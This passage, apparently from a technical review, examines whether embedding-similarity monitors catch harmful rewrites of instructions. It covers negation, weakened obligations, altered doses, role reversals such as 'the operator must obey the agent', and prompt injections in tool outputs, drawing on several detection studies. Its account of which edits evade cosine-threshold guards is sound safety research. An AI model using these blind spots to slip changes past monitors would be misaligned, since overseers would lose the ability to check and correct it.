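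A better threshold would have helped very little. Frias measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad cases a monitor flags and the share of good cases it passes. A monitor that flags nothing gets 0.5. Even with the threshold tuned on the test data, the guard reached only 0.573 on the project's corpus and 0.550 on the separate one.

Harmful rewrites tended to score closer to the approved instruction than faithful ones did, so the overall AUROC was only 0.285 on the first corpus and 0.267 on the second. Reversing the alarm to flag rewrites that are too close would, in principle, give an AUROC of 0.733 on the second corpus, but it would flag an exact copy of the approved instruction first.

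Negation was not the guard's worst problem, as the AUROC for each type of change shows:

| Type of change | Project's corpus | Separate corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Altered quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

On both corpora, the monitors were much worse at detecting weakened obligations and altered quantities than negation. Changing a "must" to a "should", or changing a dose, can be as dangerous as reversing an instruction and is harder for a human reader to spot. The multilingual benchmark *ALEE* (2026) also found that negation was the easiest of four kinds of edit for encoders to detect, though it tested a different set of edits.

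The exact figures are less reliable than the order. The corpora contain 26 and 30 harmful rewrites spread over at least four types, so each figure depends on a handful of cases, compared with only five or ten faithful rewrites. The corpora also did not match the rewrites for wording. Replacing "must" with "should" changes a single word, so its low score may reflect the size of the edit as much as the encoder's response to obligations.

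The encoder was also a poor choice for this job. On the balanced test, the guard's configuration scored 0.535 for hypotheses and 0.440 for constraints, close to chance. Restoring the embedding to its full length left both scores close to chance, at 0.490 and 0.550.

### Thresholds in shipped software

Frias searched public code for checks similar to the guard, found 36 candidates and read 11 of them. Nine of the 11 compared a cosine similarity with a fixed threshold, and the thresholds ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. Frias warns that these counts don't measure how common such checks are.

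Frias then applied five thresholds taken from real software or vendors' advice (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) to the balanced corpus. Across all 90 combinations of threshold, encoder configuration and task, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

An encoder can have a good AUROC and still do badly here because the best threshold depends on the wording. That threshold shifted by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264, between texts with many shared words and texts with few. A threshold strict enough to catch reversals among closely worded rewrites also rejects faithful rewrites that use different words. The AUROC within each column of the design doesn't show this problem, but the problem affects any monitor with one fixed threshold.

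Frias tested the practical effect in two widely used toolkits for building applications on language models, at their default settings but not inside a working application. LlamaIndex includes a grader that accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's corpora, it accepted between 42.5 and 85 percent of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. LangChain has a filter that removes a document as redundant at a similarity of 0.95, and in 20 to 90 percent of cases it removed the document that disagreed.

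Ordinary software tests would not have caught this. Frias looked through the test suites of four frameworks and found no case in which two texts have similar wording but opposite decisions.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) found a similar trade-off with user queries, though it did not focus on negation. A semantic cache stores answers and reuses one when a new query is similar enough to an old one. On a set of short search queries, a similarity threshold of 0.80 let the cache answer 85.6 percent of queries, with an error rate of 34.3 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the error rate to 1.4 percent, but the cache then answered only 10.9 percent of queries.

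### Three repairs that failed on new texts

Frias tested the repairs that a developer would probably try first. For two of them, Frias fixed the settings on the balanced corpus and chose the standard for success in advance. The third result came from an earlier test. The table gives the scores on the guard's two corpora. The NLI scores are AUROCs, and chance is 0.5 for all the scores.

| Repair | Project's corpus | Separate corpus |
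|---|---|---|
| Switch to mxbai | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine cosine with lexical overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Use an NLI model | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Switching to mxbai failed, even though mxbai was one of the two best encoders on the balanced test. Its sensitivity to reversals was too weak to offset the effect of shared words in texts with natural differences in wording.

The second repair seems better suited to the problem. A monitor can easily compute lexical overlap, so Frias fitted a logistic regression that uses both the overlap and the cosine similarity. Frias predicted that it would reach the required 0.70 on the separate corpus, but it did not. In the project's corpus, faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50, below the average of 0.65 for harmful changes. In the separate corpus, faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. The relationship between wording and meaning differed between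 the two corpora, so a correction fitted to one writer's habits didn't work on another's.

The result for the NLI model is less conclusive. Its confidence interval on the separate corpus runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the monitor could be useless or moderately useful. The result does show that the model's 0.831 on familiar texts did not predict its performance on new ones. A team that tested only on its own examples would have shipped either of these two repairs with some confidence.

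Frias also came across a pipeline that tried to improve its comparisons by projecting finished embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry. If the original embeddings u and v have length 1, the new distance is

d = (1/√c) · arcosh(1 + ½ sinh²(2√c) · ‖u − v‖²),

where c > 0 sets the curvature. This always increases with the ordinary distance ‖u − v‖, which itself increases as the cosine falls. The projection therefore leaves every ranking exactly as it was. Training an encoder in hyperbolic space from the start is a different matter, and this result says nothing against it.

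### How far the audit can be trusted

Frias acknowledges the study's limits. Each cell has only ten pairs, one person assigned the labels, and one model generated the texts, which are mostly short instructions about software and clinical work. The audit covers a single deployed system. The "separate" corpus came from another session of a language model rather than from an independent person. The evidence for the confounder is strong because it appeared in every configuration, but any one encoder's exact AUROC could easily change in a larger test.

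*MOLDCAST* (2026) builds a larger collection with matched wording from real Wikipedia edits in which a small factual change reverses the verdict on a claim. It takes the sentences before and after the edit, a and b, and makes a paraphrase a′ by translating a into German and back. Since a and b are nearly identical, the wording of a′ differs from both by about the same amount, but its meaning agrees only with a. This gives 1,966 pairs for testing and 17,978 for training. The edits mostly change facts such as numbers and names, so the collection covers altered quantities better than reversed commands.

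In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to edit documents so that each supported the negation of a claim it had originally supported. They collected 63,372 pairs of originals and edits, then compared how search systems scored the two documents for the original query. When the edit changed less than 2 percent of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58 percent of pairs and a small Jina encoder did so in 56 percent. BM25, an older method that scores documents by the query words they contain, scored the original higher in 84 percent.

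Abrishamchian and colleagues read the preference near 50 percent as a failure of the encoders, but it need not be an error, because the queries name a topic and a document that denies a claim can be as relevant to that topic as one that affirms it. BM25 may have preferred the originals because the edits removed some of the query's words. For a monitor, the typical gap between the two scores is more useful, and it was about 0.01 for both encoders. Negating a claim inside a full document barely changed the similarity, which agrees with Keuren and colleagues' finding for longer sentences.

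### Encoders trained on negation

If the training pairs are partly responsible, different pairs should help. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* by training MPNet further on a dataset called HedgeTriple. To build it, a language model rewrote each of 31,000 sentences in six ways. Four rewrites negate the sentence, using "not", words like "no" or "never", prefixes and suffixes, or an opposite word. The other two hedge it, as in "I will probably go to school". Contrastive training then treats the hedged versions as matches for the original and the negated ones as non-matches.

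One of their examples shows the effect. Before training, "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After training, the similarities were 0.39 and 0.85.

Truong and colleagues used several benchmarks, including NevIR. Each NevIR item has two search queries that differ by a negation and two documents, one correct for each query. A model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random ranking scores 25 percent. A model that ignores the negation gets no credit because it ranks the same document first both times. MPNet's original score of 8.1 percent therefore suggests that it mostly ignored negation.

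After training on HedgeTriple, the score rose to 40.6 percent. Two other encoders, whose negation training examples mostly add "not" to the main verb, scored 14.6 and 18.1 percent. Truong and colleagues conclude that the variety of negations matters more than the number of examples. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) also found that a balanced mix of negation types made models learn NevIR faster.

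The gain came with lower scores on other tasks. MPNet's average over 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but its score for ordinary retrieval fell from 43.1 to 35.8 and its score for clustering from 43.7 to 36.9. A monitor that only checks rewrites might not need those abilities, but one that also searches a store of known attacks would.

Hedging is a more serious concern for a safety monitor. Frias names this work as something to build on, and points out that weakening an obligation is a form of hedging. But HedgeTriple trains the encoder to place a hedged sentence *near* the original, which is reasonable for a statement of fact, where "probably" leaves most of the meaning intact. If this training generalized to instructions, it would move "should" closer to "must", and Frias's guard did worst on that change. Neither Truong and colleagues nor Frias tested the retrained encoder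 on such instructions.

Cao's adapter leaves the encoder unchanged and reweights the embedding's dimensions. For each dimension, Cao calculates how much it raises the similarity of a sentence to its paraphrase above the similarity to its negation, averaged over training examples. Calling this average v̄ₖ for dimension k, the weight is

wₖ = exp(a·v̄ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(a·v̄ᵢ),

where a controls how strongly the weights favor the helpful dimensions. The monitor multiplies each embedding by these weights before computing the cosine.

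On simple negations, this raised the average accuracy of the eight encoders from 77.3 to 81.9 percent and lowered their correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point. That loss is much smaller than the loss from Moghadasi's sentiment repair, but so is the change to the embedding.

The adapter did better on SemAntoNeg, a benchmark in which the encoder has to pick the right paraphrase from three options, and a negation and an opposite word can cancel out. Training on 200 examples from the benchmark raised average accuracy from 59.2 to 73.7 percent, but weights learned from simple negations raised it by only 2.4 points. Frias's repairs also did much less for text unlike the kind they were fitted to.

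### Encoded, but outweighed

These gains suggest that the original embeddings already contained some of the information. The clearest analysis of how it gets lost comes from research on models that compare captions with images. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, which embeds both in the same space.

For a caption such as "a cat", CLIP scored an image with the object above one without it in 88 percent of comparisons. Changing the caption to "no cat" should reverse the order, but CLIP scored the image without the object higher in only 11 percent of comparisons. The rankings for the original and negated captions were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

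The caption's embedding did record the negation. Subtracting the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" gave similar directions for different objects, and this difference alone ranked images correctly 70 percent of the time. To find out why the full score ignored it, Alshehri and colleagues split the caption's embedding t into a part explained by the plain mention of the object and a remainder. For an image embedding v, the score is then

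v · t = v · t_mention + v · t_remainder.

The first term gives higher scores to images that contain the object, and it varies much more from image to image than the second term, the remainder, which carries the negation. Multiplying the remainder by larger and larger factors raised accuracy on "no X" from 12 to about 66 percent, so some of the logical information was present but outweighed. Amplification didn't help with "neither A nor B" because the remainder itself pointed the wrong way.

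Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Five versions of CLIP with extra training on negation or word order scored between 9 and 19 percent on "no X", all far below chance.

*NSFL* (2026) applies amplification to text search. For a plain query q₁, its negated version q₂ and a document d, it replaces the similarity S(q₂, d) with

2·S(q₂, d) − S(q₁, d) = S(q₂, d) + [S(q₂, d) − S(q₁, d)].

The term in brackets is the change in score caused by the negation, so the formula counts that change twice. Using the formula raised the share of NevIR items with both rankings correct by 19 to 25 points, with no retraining. This is good evidence that text encoders, too, often shift in the right direction when a sentence is negated, but not far enough.

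High similarity between the embeddings of a phrase and its negation does not by itself establish that a model fails to encode the negation, as the results for CLIP show. *The Sound of Absence* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) nevertheless draws that conclusion about models that match sounds with captions, because they give "a sound of cat meowing" and "no cat meowing sound" similar embeddings. The paper's remedy was to subtract a fifth of the denied sound's embedding from the caption's, which improved multiple-choice answers but hardly helped retrieval.

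*Know-Thy-Not* (2026) goes further and argues that the single-embedding format cannot reject a negated concept. That may be true of matching captions with images, since an image has no word for what is absent. Comparing two written instructions is easier because both can contain a "not", and the results for BGE and mxbai show that a cosine between single vectors can reflect a reversal.

Taking negation out of the comparison worked best for CLIP. Alshehri and colleagues used CLIP only to estimate the probability p that the object is present, and computed 1 − p for "no X". This was correct in 88.7 percent of comparisons, almost exactly the rate at which CLIP detects objects. The method needs a query that is already separated into an object and a "no". If a monitor could reliably identify the action in an instruction and whether the instruction requires or forbids it, it could compare those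 directly and would have little need for a similarity threshold.

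## Can it see who does what to whom?

"The agent must obey the operator" and "The operator must obey the agent" contain the same words, so their lexical overlap is 1. Rewriting the first as the second would put an AI agent in charge of the person meant to supervise it. In a *role reversal* like this one, the one who acts and the one acted on swap places. The swap adds and removes no words, so a monitor can't catch it by checking for an added "not".

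### Why an average can lose the roles

With fixed word vectors such as GloVe's, mean pooling averages the same six vectors for both sentences, and word order does not affect the average. The two embeddings are identical, so their cosine is exactly 1 and no classifier can tell them apart. Singh and Agarwal (2026) point out in *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* that this happens with any reordering of the same words.

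A transformer encoder can avoid this, because its *attention* mechanism adjusts each token's vector based on the tokens around it, and the model also receives each token's position. The word "agent" can therefore get one vector as the subject and another as the object. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) offers some evidence that word order affects these vectors. Classifiers could not recover a noun's grammatical role from the model's vectors after nearby words were shuffled in unusual sentences, where the words' meanings did not indicate the role.

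Distinct token vectors are not quite enough, though. Let a and p be the vectors for "agent" and "operator", and suppose the encoder marks the doer by adding a vector s and the receiver by adding a vector o. The two sentences then contribute

(a + s) + (p + o) and (p + s) + (a + o),

which are equal. Every token records its own role, yet the average loses who had which. The roles survive only if the mark interacts with the word it is attached to, for example if the encoder multiplies the doer's vector by a matrix S and the receiver's by a matrix O. The sums then differ by

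(Sa + Op) − (Sp + Oa) = (S − O)(a − p).

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) analyzes language models in terms of such pairings of a "filler" (here the word) with a role. In this simplified model, the difference shrinks as a and p become more alike, so swapping "operator" and "user" should move the embedding less than swapping "operator" and "backup". This is a problem because the swaps that make a plausible and dangerous instruction usually involve two similar parties.

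### Four language models and their readers

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, measured how much roles affect the cosine. They took 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with a passive version that keeps the roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and with a reversal ("The author saved the lawyer"). In BERT, GPT-2 and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the reversal tended to be closer to the original than the passive was. About 120 people rated a subset of the same pairs and judged the passive closer.

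Word overlap, the confounder that Frias identified for negation, is also present here. The reversal has an overlap of 1 with the original, while the passive adds "was" and "by", which lowers its overlap to 0.67. A second experiment used 12 sentence structures, including "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to", each with both assignments of roles. When two sentences differed in only one grammatical feature, pairs with the same roles were closer than pairs with different roles in three of the four models. When they differed in two or three features, this was true in none of the models, and in GPT-2 the pairs with different roles were closer. Roles therefore affect the cosine a little, but much less than grammar does.

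Denning and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to judge whether two sentences had the same roles. Classifiers that used the models' internal vectors mostly had accuracy below 0.6. For the best layer, accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995, depending on which sentence structures the researchers held out for testing. Classifiers that used BERT's attention weights reached 0.79 with the best of its 144 attention heads, with little variation.

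Picking the best head inflates the result somewhat, but the result is still a useful control because it shows that this kind of classifier can find roles when the signal is there. BERT apparently computes who did what but carries little of that information into the vectors that an encoder would pool, at least in a form that a weighted sum can detect. None of these models had the contrastive training that produces a sentence encoder, so the result describes the models before that training, not finished encoders.

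The models' word predictions show a similar weakness. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) found that models reacted less when two participants swapped roles than when a new participant replaced one of them, and the small version of GPT-2 didn't react to the swap at all.

### Editing the meaning instead of the words

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) generates many minimal pairs of this kind for testing actual encoders. A parser converts a sentence into an *Abstract Meaning Representation* (AMR), a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose labeled edges are the relations between them. In the graph for "The snake bites the tiger", an edge labeled ARG0 leads from the biting to the snake, the doer, and one labeled ARG1 leads to the tiger. A rule swaps the two labels, and a text generator turns the new graph into "The tiger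 bites the snake". An NLI model then compares the two sentences, and the pair is kept only if the model is more than 90 percent confident that they contradict each other.

Each test item also includes a true paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". An encoder passes the item if it places the paraphrase strictly closer to the original than it places the edited sentence. *Triplet accuracy* is the share of items it passes. Two people checked 200 of the edits, and each found that at least 98 percent had changed the meaning.

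The 29 encoders did much worse when the paraphrases' wording overlapped less with that of the originals. In the smaller of two collections, the average overlap was 0.90 and the encoders' mean triplet accuracy was 92 percent. In the larger one, where ChatGPT had written the paraphrases, the overlap was 0.40 and the mean accuracy was 58 percent. LaBSE's accuracy fell from 97 percent, the highest in the smaller collection, to 55 percent in the larger one.

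Li and colleagues also report the percentage of cases in which each type of edit confuses an encoder. The table lists these percentages beside each type's share of the larger collection.

| Edit | Reported figure | Share of test items |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym replaces a word | 30.96% | 30.4% |
| Negation | 29.17% | 36.5% |
| Role swap | 20.84% | 15.3% |
| Detail removed | 10.33% | 9.6% |
| More general word ("snake" to "animal") | 8.69% | 8.2% |

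The first column almost certainly shows each edit type's share of all failures, because the five figures add up to 99.99 percent and each is close to that type's share of the test items. Li and colleagues read the figures as failure rates and conclude that encoders handle negation and antonyms worst. But an edit type that makes up a third of the test would account for about a third of the failures even if it were no harder than the rest.

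On that reading, the ranking reverses. Role swaps make up only 15 percent of the items but 21 percent of the failures, so they become the hardest edit and negation the easiest. With an overall failure rate of about 42 percent on the larger collection, encoders would fail roughly 57 percent of the role swaps and 33 percent of the negations.

Even these estimates need some care, because the "role swap" in *Sentence Smith* exchanges two randomly chosen nodes of the graph, which may not be a doer and a receiver. One edit turned "Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau, found the gold" into "Jean-Marc Klonau a Wenger resident found gold". An encoder could pass that item by reacting to the garbled names.

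### Role swaps across 275 languages

*ALEE* uses the same method but always swaps ARG0 and ARG1. Each item pairs a non-English sentence with its English translation, and the swap changes only the English. The encoder passes if the non-English sentence is closer to the true translation than to the edited one, so guessing gives 0.5. This largely removes the problem of shared wording, since neither English version shares many words with a sentence in, say, Finnish.

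Three collections of translated texts cover 200, 61 and 275 languages. Averaged over the 17 encoders, the triplet accuracies were:

| Edit | 200 languages | 61 languages | 275 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Role swap | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Antonym | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| More general word | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The higher scores on negation than on role swaps fit the corrected reading of *Sentence Smith*, but the gap is only three to six points, and some encoders score higher on role swaps. LaBSE, for example, scored 0.903 on role swaps and 0.896 on negation in the 200-language collection.

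Larger models did not do better overall. Qwen3-Embedding is built on a *decoder*, the type of model that generates text in chatbots. Its score rose from 0.69 to 0.80 as it grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but LaBSE scored 0.88 with roughly a tenth as many. LaBSE had an advantage because it was trained to match translations, which is also what *ALEE* tests. It scored 55 percent on the reworded English paraphrases in *Sentence Smith*, which suggests that its lead would not carry over to a monitor comparing two English instructions.

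Some of the role-swapped sentences are nonsense. One original describes a team looking for an effect of tidal forces between the dark matter of two galaxies. In the edited version, the effects come from "the team forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken", and the Milky Way is no longer mentioned. *ALEE* defends such items as valid because the meaning has changed and the encoder should detect the change.

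That is true, but an encoder can detect the missing galaxy without representing who did what, so the published accuracies probably overstate sensitivity to roles. A good control would pass each English sentence through the parser and generator unedited and measure how often encoders still rank the original higher. The swaps that worry a monitor's operator also tend to read naturally in both directions, like the one about the agent and the operator.

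Longer texts made the task harder. In the collection with 61 languages, accuracy was 9.4 percent lower for texts of several sentences than for single sentences, and 15.4 percent lower for whole paragraphs. In the collection with 275 languages, it was 16.0 percent lower for paragraphs than for sentences. Each edit changed only one sentence, so the rest of the paragraph diluted its effect.

Accuracy was also higher for languages with more text in CC-100, a web corpus often used for training, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.73 in the two largest collections. It was lower for languages that the tokenizer cuts into many small pieces. On Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, encoders typically scored 10 to 20 percent below their own averages, and their ranking changed.

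An encoder may fail here for reasons that have little to do with roles. If it represents Romansh poorly, both English versions will seem about equally far from the Romansh sentence. A monitor for Romansh users would work poorly whatever the cause, and an encoder's average over all languages does not show how well it will do on one of them.

Training on swapped sentences is an obvious remedy. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) tried it by mixing 23,857 near-misses, made by changing negations, the order of participants or spatial relations, into about 100,000 ordinary search examples. The training made the encoder generalize less well in retrieval. The near-miss examples also used an exact copy of each sentence as its match, so they never included a reworded sentence that keeps its roles, which is the kind of rewrite a monitor has to let through.

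### Who is entitled to give the instruction

Safety also depends on the role of whoever gives an instruction. "Forward the report to the new address" is a normal request from the user, but it may be an attack if it appears on a web page that an agent is reading. An encoder that receives only this sentence produces the same vector in both cases. A role reversal at least changes the word order, but here the text is identical, so a better encoder or classifier won't help unless it also receives the source or the surrounding instructions.

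In a *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model will process, to divert the model from its task. Many detectors flag any instruction in such text. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this causes false alarms, because a tool's output often contains legitimate advice. They rank the developer's system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above a tool's output. They then compare each input with the instruction that outranks it and sort inputs into three classes.

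In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for shoe coupons and a search tool returns a list of discounts. The list alone is a *non-instruction* input. If the output also includes a suggestion to try the coupons at checkout, it is an *aligned* instruction. An output containing an instruction for the model to role-play a resale scam is *misaligned*.

The detector reads the attention weights of the language model that is processing the input. For token i of the input and token j of the higher-priority instruction, it collects the weights from all layers and heads into a vector zᵢⱼ. Jia and colleagues compare two ways of reducing these vectors to one:

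average first: classify the mean of zᵢⱼ over all pairs,

encode first: classify the mean of f(zᵢⱼ) over all pairs,

where f is a small trained network. To see why the order matters, take two token pairs with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in one input, and 0 and 1 in another. Both average to 0.5. If f keeps only the amount above 0.5, the averages become 0 and 0.25, and the strong single connection is visible again.

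Encoding first usually worked better. For injections in tool outputs, accuracy over the three classes rose to 98 percent from 95 or 96, depending on the language model. On the rule-following part of IHEval, a separate benchmark, the share of misaligned instructions missed fell from 14 to 4 percent with Qwen3-8B, but only from 10 to 9 percent with Llama 3.1. On a third benchmark, false positive rates fell from 3–15 percent to 0–6 percent, while missed attacks rose from none to as many as 5 percent. Part of the drop in false positives may therefore reflect a less sensitive detector.

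When the injection was in the user's message, a text classifier trained on the same data but reading only the input missed 72 percent of misaligned instructions in the teaching domain and flagged 25 percent of acceptable inputs in shopping. The attention-based detector's error rates were at most 1 percent in every domain. For tool outputs, however, the text classifier made no errors in four of the eight domains. GPT-4o wrote the test cases, and many of the tool-output injections were evidently recognizable from their wording alone, so this half of the benchmark is a weak test of whether a detector takes authority into account.

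The gain from encoding first is consistent with the earlier point about averages, but it involves attention weights, not the token vectors that a sentence encoder pools. Jia and colleagues did not test an embedding-distance monitor, and their detector needs access to the language model's internals. It also detects whether an instruction conflicts with a higher-priority one, which is only a proxy for whether the instruction lacks authority. If a tool's output contains an instruction that fits the user's task, the detector would probably class that instruction as aligned, even if nobody gave the tool permission to issue instructions.

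## Can it see a small edit that makes a text false or dangerous?

An instruction to give a patient 5 mg of morphine can become lethal if the 5 turns into 50. An edit like this replaces one number, unit, name or fact, so nearly all of the encoder's input stays the same. In Frias's audit, altered quantities were even harder to detect than negations. Text length also matters, because one changed word is a smaller part of a longer text.

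### How length dilutes an edit

Take an encoder that uses mean pooling, and suppose that each of the n token vectors has length 1. Replacing the token vector hᵢ with hᵢ′ moves the average by

e′ − e = (hᵢ′ − hᵢ) / n.

If an edit changes one of the n token vectors being averaged, and each has length 1, the average moves by at most 2/n, because two such vectors are at most 2 apart. That is 0.2 for an instruction of 10 tokens and 0.02 for one of 100. The actual shift is usually smaller when one number replaces another, since numbers tend to have similar vectors. If the vectors for "5" and "50" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, they are about 0.63 apart, and the average moves by about 0.063 in the shorter instruction and 0.0063 in the longer one.

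Cosine distance can shrink faster still, because for a small angle θ it is about θ²/2. If the average vector has a length of 0.7 in both texts, the edit can produce a distance of at most about 0.04 in the short text and 0.0004 in the long one, a hundredth as much. (When the tokens have little in common, the average vector itself gets shorter as the text grows, and the drop is closer to a tenth.)

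*DLI-IT*, a system that identifies drugs from pictures of their labels, had this problem with averaged word vectors. The labels also include directions for use, cautions and addresses, and these diluted the average until it no longer represented the drug.

Contextual encoders follow the 2/n rule only roughly. Changing one token also changes the vectors of the tokens around it, which can increase the edit's effect on the embedding. Tokens also differ in influence. According to *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023), topical words dominate a sentence's embedding after contrastive training. A dose is rarely the topic of a text, so it may well have less influence than the average token.

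The position of an edit also affects how much it changes the embedding. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) found that inserting irrelevant text at the beginning of a document lowered its similarity to the original by up to 12.3 percent more than inserting it at the end. Deleting half of the sentences from the middle still left a median similarity of 95 percent. Even so, averaging the sentences' own embeddings approximates the document's embedding fairly well. A weighted sum of them, with larger weights for earlier sentences, accounted for about 88 percent of the variance in the document's embedding.

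Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that variety of content matters more than length. For k sentence vectors of length 1 with an average pairwise cosine distance of C, they prove that the average distance between the pooled vector and its sentences is

1 − √(1 − C·(k − 1)/k).

For ten sentences, this is about 0.05 when C is 0.1, and 0.2 when C is 0.4. A forbidden instruction is therefore harder to find by similarity in a document that covers many subjects than in one of the same length about a single subject. *ALEE*'s lower accuracy on paragraphs than on single sentences is consistent with either explanation.

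Text length can also affect similarity scores. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured the average similarity between different comments at each length. With the encoder BGE, the average rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. A BGE monitor that flags similarities above 0.6 would therefore flag a typical pair of 150-word comments but not a typical pair of 10-word comments.

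### One wrong fact in a hundred words

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) ran a large-scale test of the effect of a single false fact. The source texts were encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic passages, averaging 116 words. For each one, a language model wrote a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium", and a faithful rewrite in a different style.

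The small, 80-million-parameter encoder gave the original and the altered copy an average similarity of 0.9919, compared with 0.8269 for the original and the faithful rewrite. The altered copy was closer to the original than the faithful rewrite was in 99.58 percent of 8,327 test cases. The encoder uses the last token's vector, which Adeola chose because averaging the token vectors might dilute a small change. Since it does no averaging, the 2/n rule can't fully explain the result.

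The comparison with the rewrites is uneven because the rewrites averaged 574 words, about five times the length of the originals, and their similarity fell as they got longer. Even in the quarter of cases with the least expansion, the rewrite scored 0.12 lower in similarity than the altered copy on average. The 0.9919 figure doesn't depend on the rewrites, but it comes from one small encoder.

Adeola then trained the encoder to treat each altered copy as a non-match and each rewrite as a match. The share of cases in which the rewrite was closer to the original rose from 0.4 to 29 percent, but the altered copy was still closer in most cases.

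The training also made the encoder penalize omissions. Human experts gave one summary of a football article a perfect consistency rating, but its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after training. Across 1,600 summaries, the correlation between similarity and the experts' consistency ratings dropped from 0.21 to 0.02. Penalizing omissions might help a monitor that looks for deleted constraints, but not one that checks summaries. Names could also mislead the new encoder. When a summary made false claims about real people from an article, its similarity to the article rose from 0.41 to 0.89.

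### Thirteen encoders and a number

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested whether encoders can use numbers to match an answer to a question. They took questions from a financial database, such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", and had a language model write versions about values below the threshold. For each of 1,000 questions, the model then wrote two answers that differ only in the number, such as "Stock ABC has a P/E of 220" and the same sentence with 180. An encoder passes if it places the question closer to the correct answer than to the wrong one.

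They repeated the test with 17 other number formats. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the 18 formats. The five models at the top are BERT-type encoders, the next six are built on large language models, and the last two are commercial.

| Encoder | 1–999 | 0.8 | 8% | 3035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 50.8 | 50.4 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| finance-embedding | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.8 | 50.4 |
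| SimCSE-BERT | 51.3 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 50.4 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 50.6 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| MPNet | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.8 | 50.3 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 51.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 | 51.3 |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.9 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 53.7 | 69.2 | 69.9 | 52.3 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 52.1 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 49.2 |
| e5-mistral-7b | 51.5 | 66.5 | 64.8 | 49.2 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 52.1 | 74.2 | 66.6 | 49.1 |
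| Fin-E5 | 51.7 | 62.8 | 67.9 | 48.4 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 52.7 | 67.6 | 55.0 | 50.6 |

Average accuracy across all encoders and formats was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Guessing on 1,000 questions would score between about 47 and 53 percent in 95 percent of runs, so only two encoders clearly beat it on ordinary integers. The large models did much better on short numbers like 0.8, but none did well on four-digit numbers. Fin-E5, a version of e5-mistral-7b with extra training on financial text, was not clearly better than the original.

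Deng and colleagues mainly blame training that rewards overall similarity and neglects details. Tokenization probably adds to the problem. A tokenizer may split "1,100" into "1", "," and "100", which obscures the size of the number. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT, which splits words into pieces, captured numbers less exactly than a model that reads individual characters. In Deng and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell as the number of significant digits rose. But writing the numbers out as words raised accuracy only slightly, so tokenization can't be the main cause.

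The surrounding text also matters. Most encoders did better when the question was just "Which number is above 200?" and the answers were bare numbers. In another test, Deng and colleagues put each integer from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholding. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, sentences with neighboring numbers had similarities close to 1. That is reasonable for 200 and 201, but the test doesn't cover a tenfold change.

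Embeddings can reflect numbers and still score near 50 percent on this test. Encoders were much more accurate on "above" questions than on "below" questions. An encoder that always placed the larger number closer to the question would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, and so score 50 percent overall. Encoders therefore fail this test partly because they don't connect the number with the condition. A monitor that compares two versions of an instruction has an easier task, since it only needs to detect that the number changed.

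Deng and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the number from the embedding. They concluded that this was easier with the BERT-type encoders, because those had a higher adjusted R². But the published values range from 1.01 to 4.98, and R², the share of variance that a probe explains, cannot exceed 1. The adjustment formula is invalid when an embedding has more dimensions than there are test answers, and higher values then mean *worse* predictions.

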